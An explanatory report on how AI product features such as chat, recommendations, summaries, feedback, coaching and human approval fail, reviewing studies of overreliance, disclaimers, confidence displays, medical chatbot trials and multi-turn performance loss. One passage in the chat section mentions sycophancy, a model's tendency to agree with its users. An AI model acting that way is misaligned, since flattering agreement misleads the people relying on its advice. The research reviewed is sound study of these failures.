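# How AI Features Fail: Chat, Recommendations, Summaries, Feedback, Coaching and Human Approval

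## Six ways of putting AI in front of a person

An AI feature is the part of a product where a person encounters an AI model's output. It may be a chat window, a ranked list of films, a summary at the top of a long email thread, comments in the margin of an essay, a daily message from a fitness app, or a prompt to approve or reject a payment. The same model can be used for all six, but they fail in different ways, largely because each gives the person a different task.

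Research on human-computer interaction has long shown that an interface shapes what people do with a technology and what they think it can do. Tests of AI systems tend to leave the interface out. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) describes the usual methods. Auditors of decision aids vary the inputs and observe the outputs, researchers on polarization record what an algorithm recommends to fake accounts, and safety benchmarks check whether a language model avoids undesirable text. The paper also cites other scholars' suggestion that TikTok, the short-video app, may owe part of its popularity to a vertical layout that makes bad recommendations less noticeable.

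### Models, agents and failures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a model in its glossary as a program that turns inputs into a result, such as a forecast, a label or new text. A larger system may be built around it. A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate or summarize. Today's chatbots, summarizers and agents run on LLMs, but some features don't need one. For example, a list of recommended films may come from a much narrower program that only ranks films.

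"Agent" is harder to define. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition, and even the leading AI companies emphasize different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition emphasizes an LLM directing its own process and tool use. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that an agent works with little or no human oversight, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that asks before every purchase. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, avoid this difficulty by treating autonomy as a matter of degree. They define an agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons about it with some autonomy, and acts toward goals its user has set. It might run commands on a computer or buy goods, and how often it must ask permission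 depends on its setup.

A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system, or the exchange between system and user, goes wrong. The definition includes the exchange because people can come to harm without a malfunction. A malfunction usually means that a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended, but a person can also ask the wrong question, get a correct answer and come to harm. Wang and colleagues therefore treat failure as a breakdown between person and agent that has bad consequences for the people who use or encounter the agent.

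### Who proposes, who decides, who acts

An interaction paradigm is the form in which a user encounters an AI system, defined by who proposes, who decides, and who acts.

In chat, either the person or the system may propose something, and the person decides and acts. A recommender proposes several options, and the person picks one. A summarizer doesn't propose an action, but it selects what the reader sees before making a decision. With feedback, the person goes first by submitting a draft, and the system responds. A coaching system proposes one step after another, perhaps for months, and the person has to carry out each one. With human approval, the system proposes a single action, the person approves or rejects it, and if it is approved, the system often carries it out by itself.

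| Form | What the system receives | What it returns | What the person must still do | The error the person is badly placed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | A request in the person's own words, plus the conversation so far | A reply that the person can follow up | Supply the facts that matter, judge the reply, act on it | Advice that fits the question and not the situation, because a fact never came up |
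| Recommendation | Past behaviour or a stated need, and a stock of items | A ranked list of options | Compare and choose | A better option far down the list, or missing from it |
| Summary | One or more documents | A shorter version | Decide what to believe or do, and when to open the original | An omission, or a claim stronger than the source supports |
| Feedback | A piece of the person's work | Judgements, corrections, suggested changes | Sort good comments from bad ones and revise | A fault that drew no comment, or praise the work did not earn |
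| Coaching | A goal and a record of progress | The next task, an explanation, encouragement | Do the work and change | Slow drift: progress in the app without progress in life |
| Human approval | A task or a case, often with access to tools and records | One proposed action or verdict | Check it, say yes or no, answer for the result | One harmful proposal among many sound ones |

*Unpacking Human-AI interactions* (Tsiakas and Murray-Rust, 2024) describes interactions in finer detail. It breaks them down into single messages between user and model, such as supplying a training example, validating a prediction or asking for an explanation, and then combines the messages into patterns. This is useful to a developer building the exchange but less useful for tracing responsibility, since the same message from the user, such as "yes", may end a chat or release a payment.

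### One worker's back pain in six forms

Suppose a warehouse worker has had lower back pain for three weeks. Her left foot has also started going numb, which a doctor would want to know about, but she does not connect the two. Every product she uses runs on the same unmodified LLM.

She asks a chatbot what helps with back pain after heavy lifting. The reply is sensible and would suit most people who ask that question. She had to describe her condition herself, and she left out the foot because it did not seem relevant.

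Her insurer's app offers a ranked list of ten exercise programmes. Now she only has to choose, and she carefully compares the top three. But comparing them won't show her that the right choice, an appointment with a doctor, was never among the items the app can recommend.

A physiotherapist records a patient's numbness on the ninth page of the notes. The model summarizes the file in half a page for the company doctor, including the lifting, the pain scores and the poor sleep but leaving out the numbness. The doctor reads the summary between two patients, and could find the omission only by reading the full notes, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

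The worker then drafts a stretching plan and asks for feedback. The model reorders two exercises, adds a rest day and praises the structure. The feedback on the plan is good, but it doesn't address whether she should be stretching at all, because that depends on her body and she submitted only the plan.

As a coach, the model sets her exercises each morning for eight weeks, adjusts them to what she logged the day before and congratulates her on not missing a session. Her foot gets worse too gradually for a change to show from one morning to the next.

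Finally, an agent takes over her paperwork. It asks her to approve things such as a calendar entry, a pharmacy order and a reimbursement form. The seventh request is to approve a message telling her employer that she is fit for full duties from Monday. The approval button looks the same on all seven requests, and once she presses it, the message is sent and she can't take it back.

The chatbot could have asked about other symptoms, and the summary could have linked to page nine, but neither change would have helped with the seventh button. Similarly, Wang and colleagues argue that agents using the same model for the same task can fail differently under different configurations, because the configuration determines what a person can know, see, stop and undo.

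### Where one form ends and the next begins

In this classification, a recommendation is a ranked list of options. A single suggestion shown to the person responsible for a decision, such as hospital software displaying "refer for a scan", counts as human approval, whether or not an agent is ready to act on it, although in everyday speech it would be called a recommendation. The two are classified separately because someone given a list can compare the options, while someone given a single suggestion has to approve it or think of an alternative unaided.

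Human approval is the most common form of what engineers call a human in the loop, where a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. Its value depends on how well that person checks the output, but people tend to defer to automated suggestions (automation bias) and so accept some that are wrong (overreliance).

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) places approval on a scale of five roles that an agent can leave to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can edit the agent's work and take control at any point. A consultant contributes expertise and preferences and can request changes without taking over, while the agent plans and carries out most of the task. An approver does even less, so it matters more which actions the agent asks about. In the worker's case, the design gave a message to her employer the same weight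 as a calendar entry. The framework does not specify how an agent should detect consequential actions if the user has not listed them in advance.

Feedback assesses a piece of work, while coaching aims to change the person over time. If comments fix a student's essay but teach the student nothing, they have succeeded as feedback and failed as coaching. Many products do both, such as a tutoring program that marks today's exercise to choose tomorrow's.

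A product's name doesn't determine its form either. When someone pastes a contract into a chatbot and asks for the main points, the form is a summary, and a reader could check every sentence against the contract. If the chatbot then drafts an email to the other party and waits for permission to send it, the form changes to human approval.

### The four stages of automation

People were asking which part of a task a machine takes over before LLMs existed. Most later work builds on *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system has a separate level of automation for each one.

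Researchers still sort AI tools this way. The scoping review *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* applies the model to establishing which medicines a newly admitted hospital patient actually takes. The first stage is gathering the medication data, the second is identifying discrepancies, and the third is working out what to do about each one. The fourth stage, which might include updating the medication list or informing the care team, is outside the core task.

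The six forms cover these stages unevenly. A summary covers the first two by selecting information and condensing it, but it leaves the decision to the reader. Chat is mostly analysis. The user has to supply the information unless the chatbot can search the web or the user's files, and chat moves into decision selection when the user asks what to do. A recommendation automates part of the third stage by narrowing and ranking the options, but the user still chooses. Human approval goes further and narrows the options to one. Where an agent is involved, the system also carries out the fourth stage, and the person approves or rejects its decision before it acts. This differs from the arrangements that researchers have studied most, in which, as Wang and colleagues observe, the system retrieved, recommended or generated something and left the user to act.

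Feedback and coaching fit the scheme less well. Feedback consists of analysis and some suggested decisions, but it concerns something the person has already decided on and produced, so it starts where the four stages end. Coaching runs through the first three stages every day and always leaves the fourth to the person, since nobody else can do the worker's exercises. The purpose of coaching is to change the person, and the scheme has no stage for that.

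An error at an early stage is also harmful because sound reasoning later may not correct it. The company doctor may reason well from the half-page summary and still decide wrongly, because the mistake happened two stages before the doctor's work began.

### A rival scheme: intermittent, continuous and proactive

The six forms and the four stages don't cover when a system intervenes. *Human-AI Interaction* (van Berkel, Skov and Kjeldskov, 2021) sorts systems by that timing and by who takes the initiative.

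In intermittent interaction, the user gives an explicit cue, such as asking a phone about the weather, and the system responds, then waits for the next request. In continuous interaction, the system processes an unbroken stream of input and responds only when it has something to flag. A spell-checker works this way, as does a system that marks possible polyps on live colonoscopy video while the clinician keeps moving the endoscope and is free to ignore the marker. In proactive interaction, a sensor reading triggers an action without any request, such as turning on the lights when the user walks in.

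Van Berkel and colleagues explain the change with an example from the design theorist Donald Norman. A person reading at dusk notices the fading light, decides to get more, plans how, acts, and then compares the result with the goal. Automatic lighting removes the planning and acting, so the person can only react after the lights have changed.

This scheme groups chat, summaries and feedback on request together because all three begin with a user's cue, so it loses the differences that mattered to the worker with the numb foot. But it separates kinds of coaching that the six forms treat as one. Her coach might answer when she asks. It might buzz through a sensor belt in the middle of a lift, when her hands are full and a distraction could itself cause harm. Or it might take the heavy pallets off her list before she arrives. In that last case she may never learn that software made a decision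 about her, a possibility that van Berkel and colleagues list as a feature of proactive systems. The six forms all assume that the person knows there is an output to judge.

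## Why people accept wrong output, and what changes that

People often accept wrong AI output even when they know it came from an AI. This can happen in any of the six forms, but most of the research uses a simpler task, in which a person sees an AI's suggestion and then makes the final decision on a question with a known answer.

### How researchers measure reliance

In the standard experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Researchers sort the cases by whether the AI was right and whether the participant accepted its answer. Overreliance is the share of wrong AI answers that participants accept, and underreliance is the share of right ones they reject.

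Suppose a clerk reviews 100 insurance claims with an AI that is right about 80 of them. She follows 76 of the 80 right suggestions and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Her overreliance is 14/20, or 70%, and her underreliance is 4/80, or 5%. She gets the 76 claims right, plus at most the six where she rejected a wrong suggestion, so her accuracy is at most 82%. The AI alone would have scored 80%, so her review adds at most two points. If she finds the right answer for only three of those six claims, her accuracy is 79%, lower than the AI's alone.

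Her employer could easily miss this because she overrules the software on ten claims in a hundred, which looks diligent. But the software was right on four of those ten.

More generally, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *o* the person's overreliance, *u* the person's underreliance, and *c* the chance that the person replaces a rejected wrong answer with the right one. Final accuracy is then:

*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)*c*

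Review helps only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces, that is, if (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)*c* is larger than *au*. This gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a clerk with the same habits would correct at most 1.5 errors per hundred claims and introduce 4.75.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) counts only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's, since someone who already agreed didn't need to rely on it. It then divides the share of good advice people follow by the share of bad advice they follow. A ratio of 1 means people follow the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong. If the clerk had initially disagreed with the AI on all 100 claims, her ratio would be 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36.

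Other researchers don't collect a first answer and count any agreement with a wrong suggestion as overreliance, including agreement by coincidence. On a question with four options, random guessing would then produce 25% overreliance, so percentages from different experiments are often not comparable.

### Habit or calculation

One common explanation of overreliance treats automation bias as a habit. On this view, people think quickly and intuitively by default, and they anchor their judgment on the system's suggestion. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, when someone acts on a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, when someone overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it.

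Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose whether to check an AI's answer, even if they don't notice they are choosing. They weigh the effort of checking (the verification cost) against what a right answer is worth to them. For example, people rarely send an automatic reply to an important email from their boss without checking it, because a mistake would matter and the reply takes a second to read.

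This account gives a possible reason why explanations failed in earlier experiments. In one, participants guessed a meal's calories from a photo, and the AI's explanation listed the ingredients. The list saved them no work, because guessing the calories in each ingredient and adding them up took about as much effort as judging the whole plate.

To test the idea, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people looked for the true exit of a maze among four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time, which was close to people's accuracy alone. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

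When the route wasn't highlighted, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting it made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where following a coloured line is much easier than searching a 50-by-50 grid. The benefit disappeared when the researchers instead wrote the route out as a list of directions. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

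In a small exploratory test, the AI's suggested route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. This is some evidence that people don't blindly defer to AI, at least when the error is obvious.

The results of chatbot experiments are harder to explain by the effort of checking alone. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Two-thirds of the participants could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. Participants who asked it about a puzzle followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

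People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, and they were more confident overall. A little arithmetic is enough to check these puzzles. In a later experiment, the researchers paid participants for right answers and gave them feedback on each puzzle. This changed their overall scores, but they still did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer as their own and stop reasoning.

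The 79.8% figure covers only the puzzles on which participants chose to ask the chatbot, about half of them. Across all the puzzles where the chatbot was set to mislead, people adopted its wrong answer roughly 42% of the time.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer. The AI advice offered was almost always wrong. In one experiment, participants without AI declined 32% of the questions, while those who could ask an AI declined 2%. When a right answer earned ten cents and a wrong one cost ten cents, the figures were 41% and 8%.

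The money also led participants to ask for advice less often, and those with access to AI got 16% of the questions right instead of 11%. People without AI got 27% or 28% right. These scores don't describe everyday use, because the researchers chose a model that failed on their questions. GPT-5.5 and two other recent models often got all but the hardest one right.

The participants' mistake was believing an AI that was nearly always wrong about these films, not ignoring the money at stake. In another of the experiments, participants with access to AI were about three-quarters sure of their answers on average. At these stakes, someone who really is three-quarters sure can expect to gain five cents per question by answering and nothing by declining, so answering made sense given what they believed.

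Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Higher stakes and easier checking reduced overreliance, which we would not expect if it were a fixed habit. But people weigh the effort of checking against how often they think the AI is wrong. A fluent answer can make them greatly underestimate this, and making checking easier won't help if they see no reason to check.

### Whether people and AI do better together

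A person who always knew when to follow the AI would do at least as well as the better of the two alone. On average, people working with AI do worse than that. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed.

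The experiments used different scores, so their results were converted to Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

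The losses came from decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the combination did better (*g* = 0.19). With only 34 results for creation tasks, the true gain could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that an AI can take over. But in most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

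The benefit of combining people with AI also depended on which was better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One research team used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for two tasks. People identified 81% of bird photos correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI, which is less than the 73% they would have achieved by accepting every suggestion. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

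Most of these experiments used older AI that classified or predicted things. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the pattern was much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

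The estimate of the loss is less certain than that of the gain because only 171 of the results included a score for AI alone. The researchers also checked their agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so a direct test is still needed to show whether dividing the work caused the improvement.

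Results varied widely around all these averages, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular product. Where law or ethics requires a person to decide, the comparison with people alone may matter more than the comparison with AI alone.

### Explanations

The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of adding explanations. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people used better judgment. If the AI is more accurate than the person, anything that makes the person follow it more often will raise the average score, even if it also makes wrong answers more convincing.

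There is some evidence that explanations make people more likely to accept wrong output. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large controlled experiment that separated the effects of three features of LLM answers. Explanations on their own made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or the explanations contradicted themselves.

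The cost-benefit account fits these results. Readers can check an answer against its source, and they can spot a contradiction without looking anything up. The highlighted routes in the maze experiments worked because every wrong one visibly crossed a wall. But an LLM can explain a wrong answer fluently and consistently, which gives people more to read without making the error easier to find.

### Confidence scores and hedged wording

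Another approach is to show people when the AI is likely to be wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that LLMs often state things without hedging, which readers take as confidence. A designer could add a confidence percentage or a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". For fact-checking, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes having the model explain how the evidence affects its uncertainty as well as its verdict.

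Simple confidence displays have a weak record. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis.

Bo and colleagues tested a more detailed display, along with two other changes to the advice. They gave 400 people two hard questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) and two photos of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for right answers. Half the advice on the LSAT questions was wrong. The table gives the LSAT results for cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

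| Form of the advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Ratio of good to bad reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 1.17 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 1.35 |
| Answer implied but not stated | 37% | 42% | 1.54 |
| Disclaimer added | 44% | 29% | 1.62 |

Highlighting significantly reduced overreliance. Underreliance rose by 14 points, though that could be chance in groups of about a hundred people. The ratio did not improve significantly. People seem to have become warier of the advice in general without getting much better at picking out the bad parts.

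The colours may have been part of the problem. Red marked any word the model had given a probability below about 37%, but a word's probability can be low just because the same claim could be worded in several ways. Participants who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than participants who saw plain advice did. In the highlighting group, confidence also rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the AI than after right ones.

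### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which are designs that push people to think before they accept a suggestion. The 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement for it, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was 75% accurate. One design made participants answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them click a button to see it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. The study compared these with designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation right away, with or without a confidence score.

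When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary designs and 48% in the forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. However, people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so wrong suggestions still made participants much less accurate, even in the forcing designs.

Forcing made almost no difference overall. Participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% of the time in the ordinary designs. These averages imply that forcing made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%, which cancelled out the gain. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so answering first had no clear advantage over a delay.

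Users rated the forcing designs as more complex. Across the experiment, the more people trusted and liked a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. A company that picks the design its users prefer may therefore pick one that lets more errors through.

Later experiments with LLMs also suggest that answering before seeing the AI's advice is not enough. All of Bo and colleagues' participants did so, but those given plain advice still switched to the AI's answer in 56% of the LSAT cases where it was wrong. Having to ask for advice may not help much either. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants declined to answer about equally rarely whether the advice appeared automatically or they had to request it.

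A designer can add more friction by withholding the conclusion, but this makes good advice harder to use as well as bad. For the jar photos, Bo and colleagues gave one group the AI's calculation without its last step. Bad advice swayed participants' estimates in 57% of cases instead of 85%, but participants also ignored good advice in 33% of cases instead of 9%. They spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on the original question. Some may have decided that the calculation wasn't worth finishing.

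### Disclaimers and risk warnings

A standing disclaimer takes almost no effort to add, and most chatbots already have one. Bo and colleagues tested one that reminded people to verify the information and warned that the AI might not know their full situation. On the LSAT questions, it was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of good to bad reliance, and it took people little extra time. But participants found the advice less helpful with the disclaimer.

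This is still weak evidence for disclaimers. The improvement did not appear in the jar task, and the groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly in either task. Participants answered only four questions each, so they had little time to get used to the warning.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues the opposite, that disclaimers create overconfidence. But it rests on self-reported ratings from 52 mostly young and highly educated people, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone read the disclaimer.

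*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, November 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether a fuller warning works better in health chats. All 500 participants viewed the same five conversations, with answers generated by GPT-5.2. One group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", below the chat. The other groups first read cards, each describing a risk and showing an example of a bad answer. The researchers varied whether the cards focused on health risks and whether they explained why LLMs make such errors.

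People who had read the cards rated their trust in LLMs for health information at 2.73 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 for those who saw only the disclaimer. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general ones did, while the explanations of how LLMs work had no clear effect. But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on an LLM. Confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, not a significant difference.

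Lower trust could lead people to reject more correct answers. The researchers did not test whether participants accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, so it is unclear whether the cards would improve decisions. Participants who already knew more about AI felt more confident in their decisions after reading the cards, while those who knew less lost more trust without gaining confidence.

The cards shifted people's preferences from LLMs towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with impairments, but people still preferred LLMs for emotional companionship. Participants had to spend at least five seconds on each card, whereas people at home might close the window.

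### What changes with repeated use

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but people may use the same AI at work for years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to an algorithm.

The total effect of AI help is the immediate effect of getting help for the first time plus the habituation effect, which is the further change in people who have had help all along. Suppose an AI raises doctors' accuracy by five points on the first day, but after a year of use they check less and lose eight points. The total effect is a loss of three points, but a one-day trial would have shown a gain of five.

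Getting used to a system can also help if people learn which suggestions to distrust, but a few early mistakes may lead them to ignore good advice. When people must approve many mostly harmless actions, they may stop looking closely at each one (approval fatigue). Bo and colleagues expect something similar with a fixed disclaimer, which users can learn to ignore because it appears under both right and wrong answers.

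## Chat: information lost between person and model

Information can be lost in a chat when the person decides what to type, when the model interprets the message and replies with an answer or a question, and when the person picks out something to act on. The warehouse worker with back pain left out the most important fact, her numb foot, at the first step because she did not think it was worth mentioning. A disclaimer under the model's reply would not have recovered that fact.

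### A trial with 1,298 people

The best evidence on these losses comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

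Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of the scenarios. Some could consult one of three LLMs from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, for most a web search or their own knowledge. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, GPT-4o mentioned one in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The participants' final answers contained one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Even when the model had mentioned a relevant condition, participants left it out of their final answer about half the time or more.

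The control group had 1.76 times the LLM users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the LLM users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Participants chose correctly 43% of the time, while random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The models alone chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, which limited how much better communication could have helped.

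The models contributed to the difficulty by offering wrong conditions alongside right ones. They mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking at random from the model's suggestions.

### What the transcripts show

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out details the model needed. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model.

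The models also misinterpreted what people told them. In two conversations, the model wrote mainly about a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, it gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. Small differences in wording could also lead to very different advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

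Several participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Such questions limit what the reply will cover, even if the model has no tendency to agree with its users (sycophancy). One participant held back information to test whether the model's suggestions were right. Thirty transcripts can show how conversations fail, but they are too few to show how often each kind of failure happens.

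### Why standard tests missed the problem

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with exam questions. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. But in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered the matching scenario correctly.

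Another common method is to have a second LLM play the patient. The researchers ran 300 such conversations, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants. Their scores did not predict which scenarios people would find hard to diagnose, and only weakly predicted where people would choose the wrong course of action. One likely reason is that an LLM tends to report a scenario fully and in much the same way each time, whereas people leave out different details.

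### Would newer models do better?

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and current models are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether people using them would do better. A model that asks better questions could draw out some of the symptoms users leave out. It might also give one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities.

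The participants also had invented symptoms, so they were not frightened or in pain, and they could not check their own bodies if a question from the model went beyond the script. But their written description included the important details, while a real patient may not know which details matter. The participants were online volunteers paid £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than someone who was ill. That could have lowered everyone's scores, but it doesn't easily explain why the control group did better, since its members were recruited and paid the same way. The conditions were mostly common, and the comparison with web search might come out differently for rare diseases.

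A larger trial could help settle the question. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025 and compared help from an LLM with ordinary web search. The university does not appear to have published the results. Most evidence on 2026 models therefore comes from tests without human participants, and researchers disagree about how to interpret those tests.

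### The dispute over triage scores

In 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, the health feature of OpenAI's chatbot, recommended less urgent care than needed in 51.6% of emergencies. According to Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room*, ChatGPT Health got 93% of routine cases right but only 35.2% of non-urgent ones, where it often suggested unnecessary care.

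In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argued that much of the reported error came from the test itself. The original prompts made the model answer with a letter from A to D and did not let it ask questions. The emergency figure also rests on only four case descriptions, covering asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Ramaswamy's team ran each description in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender, and 33 of the 64 answers were not urgent enough.

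Fraile Navarro and colleagues first tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style format and 70.1% when the messages sounded like a patient's and the model could answer freely. In one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it could write an answer. Two Claude models got the case right every time in both formats.

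They then ran the original study's 60 basic case descriptions on six models, and this time free answers did slightly worse.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct across all 60 cases | Too little urgency in the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

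In the emergency cases, all the free-text errors were recommendations to see a doctor the same day. The scoring scale had no same-day option, so these counted as "within 24 to 48 hours" rather than "emergency department now". In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report.

These results make 51.6% a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies. But they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it in their region. Same-day care may also be too slow for a severe asthma attack. Advice such as "go to hospital if your reading is high" works only if the patient takes the reading and acts on it. A test with a single message can't measure whether patients do this, and Bean's participants often failed to use correct information even when it was on the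 screen.

### When a request arrives in pieces

Information can also get lost after the person has supplied all of it. For *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first published online in May 2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues took test questions that models usually answer well and split each one into pieces. In one maths problem, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%. In the split version, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on his home, and gives the price, the repairs and the rise in value in later messages.

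Another LLM played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents. On average, performance was 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. For example, GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on maths and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries.

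Rewording explains little of the drop in performance. When the researchers put all the pieces of an instruction into one message as a bulleted list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance. In a smaller experiment with two models and fairly complex instructions, the drop appeared as soon as the researchers split the instruction over two messages.

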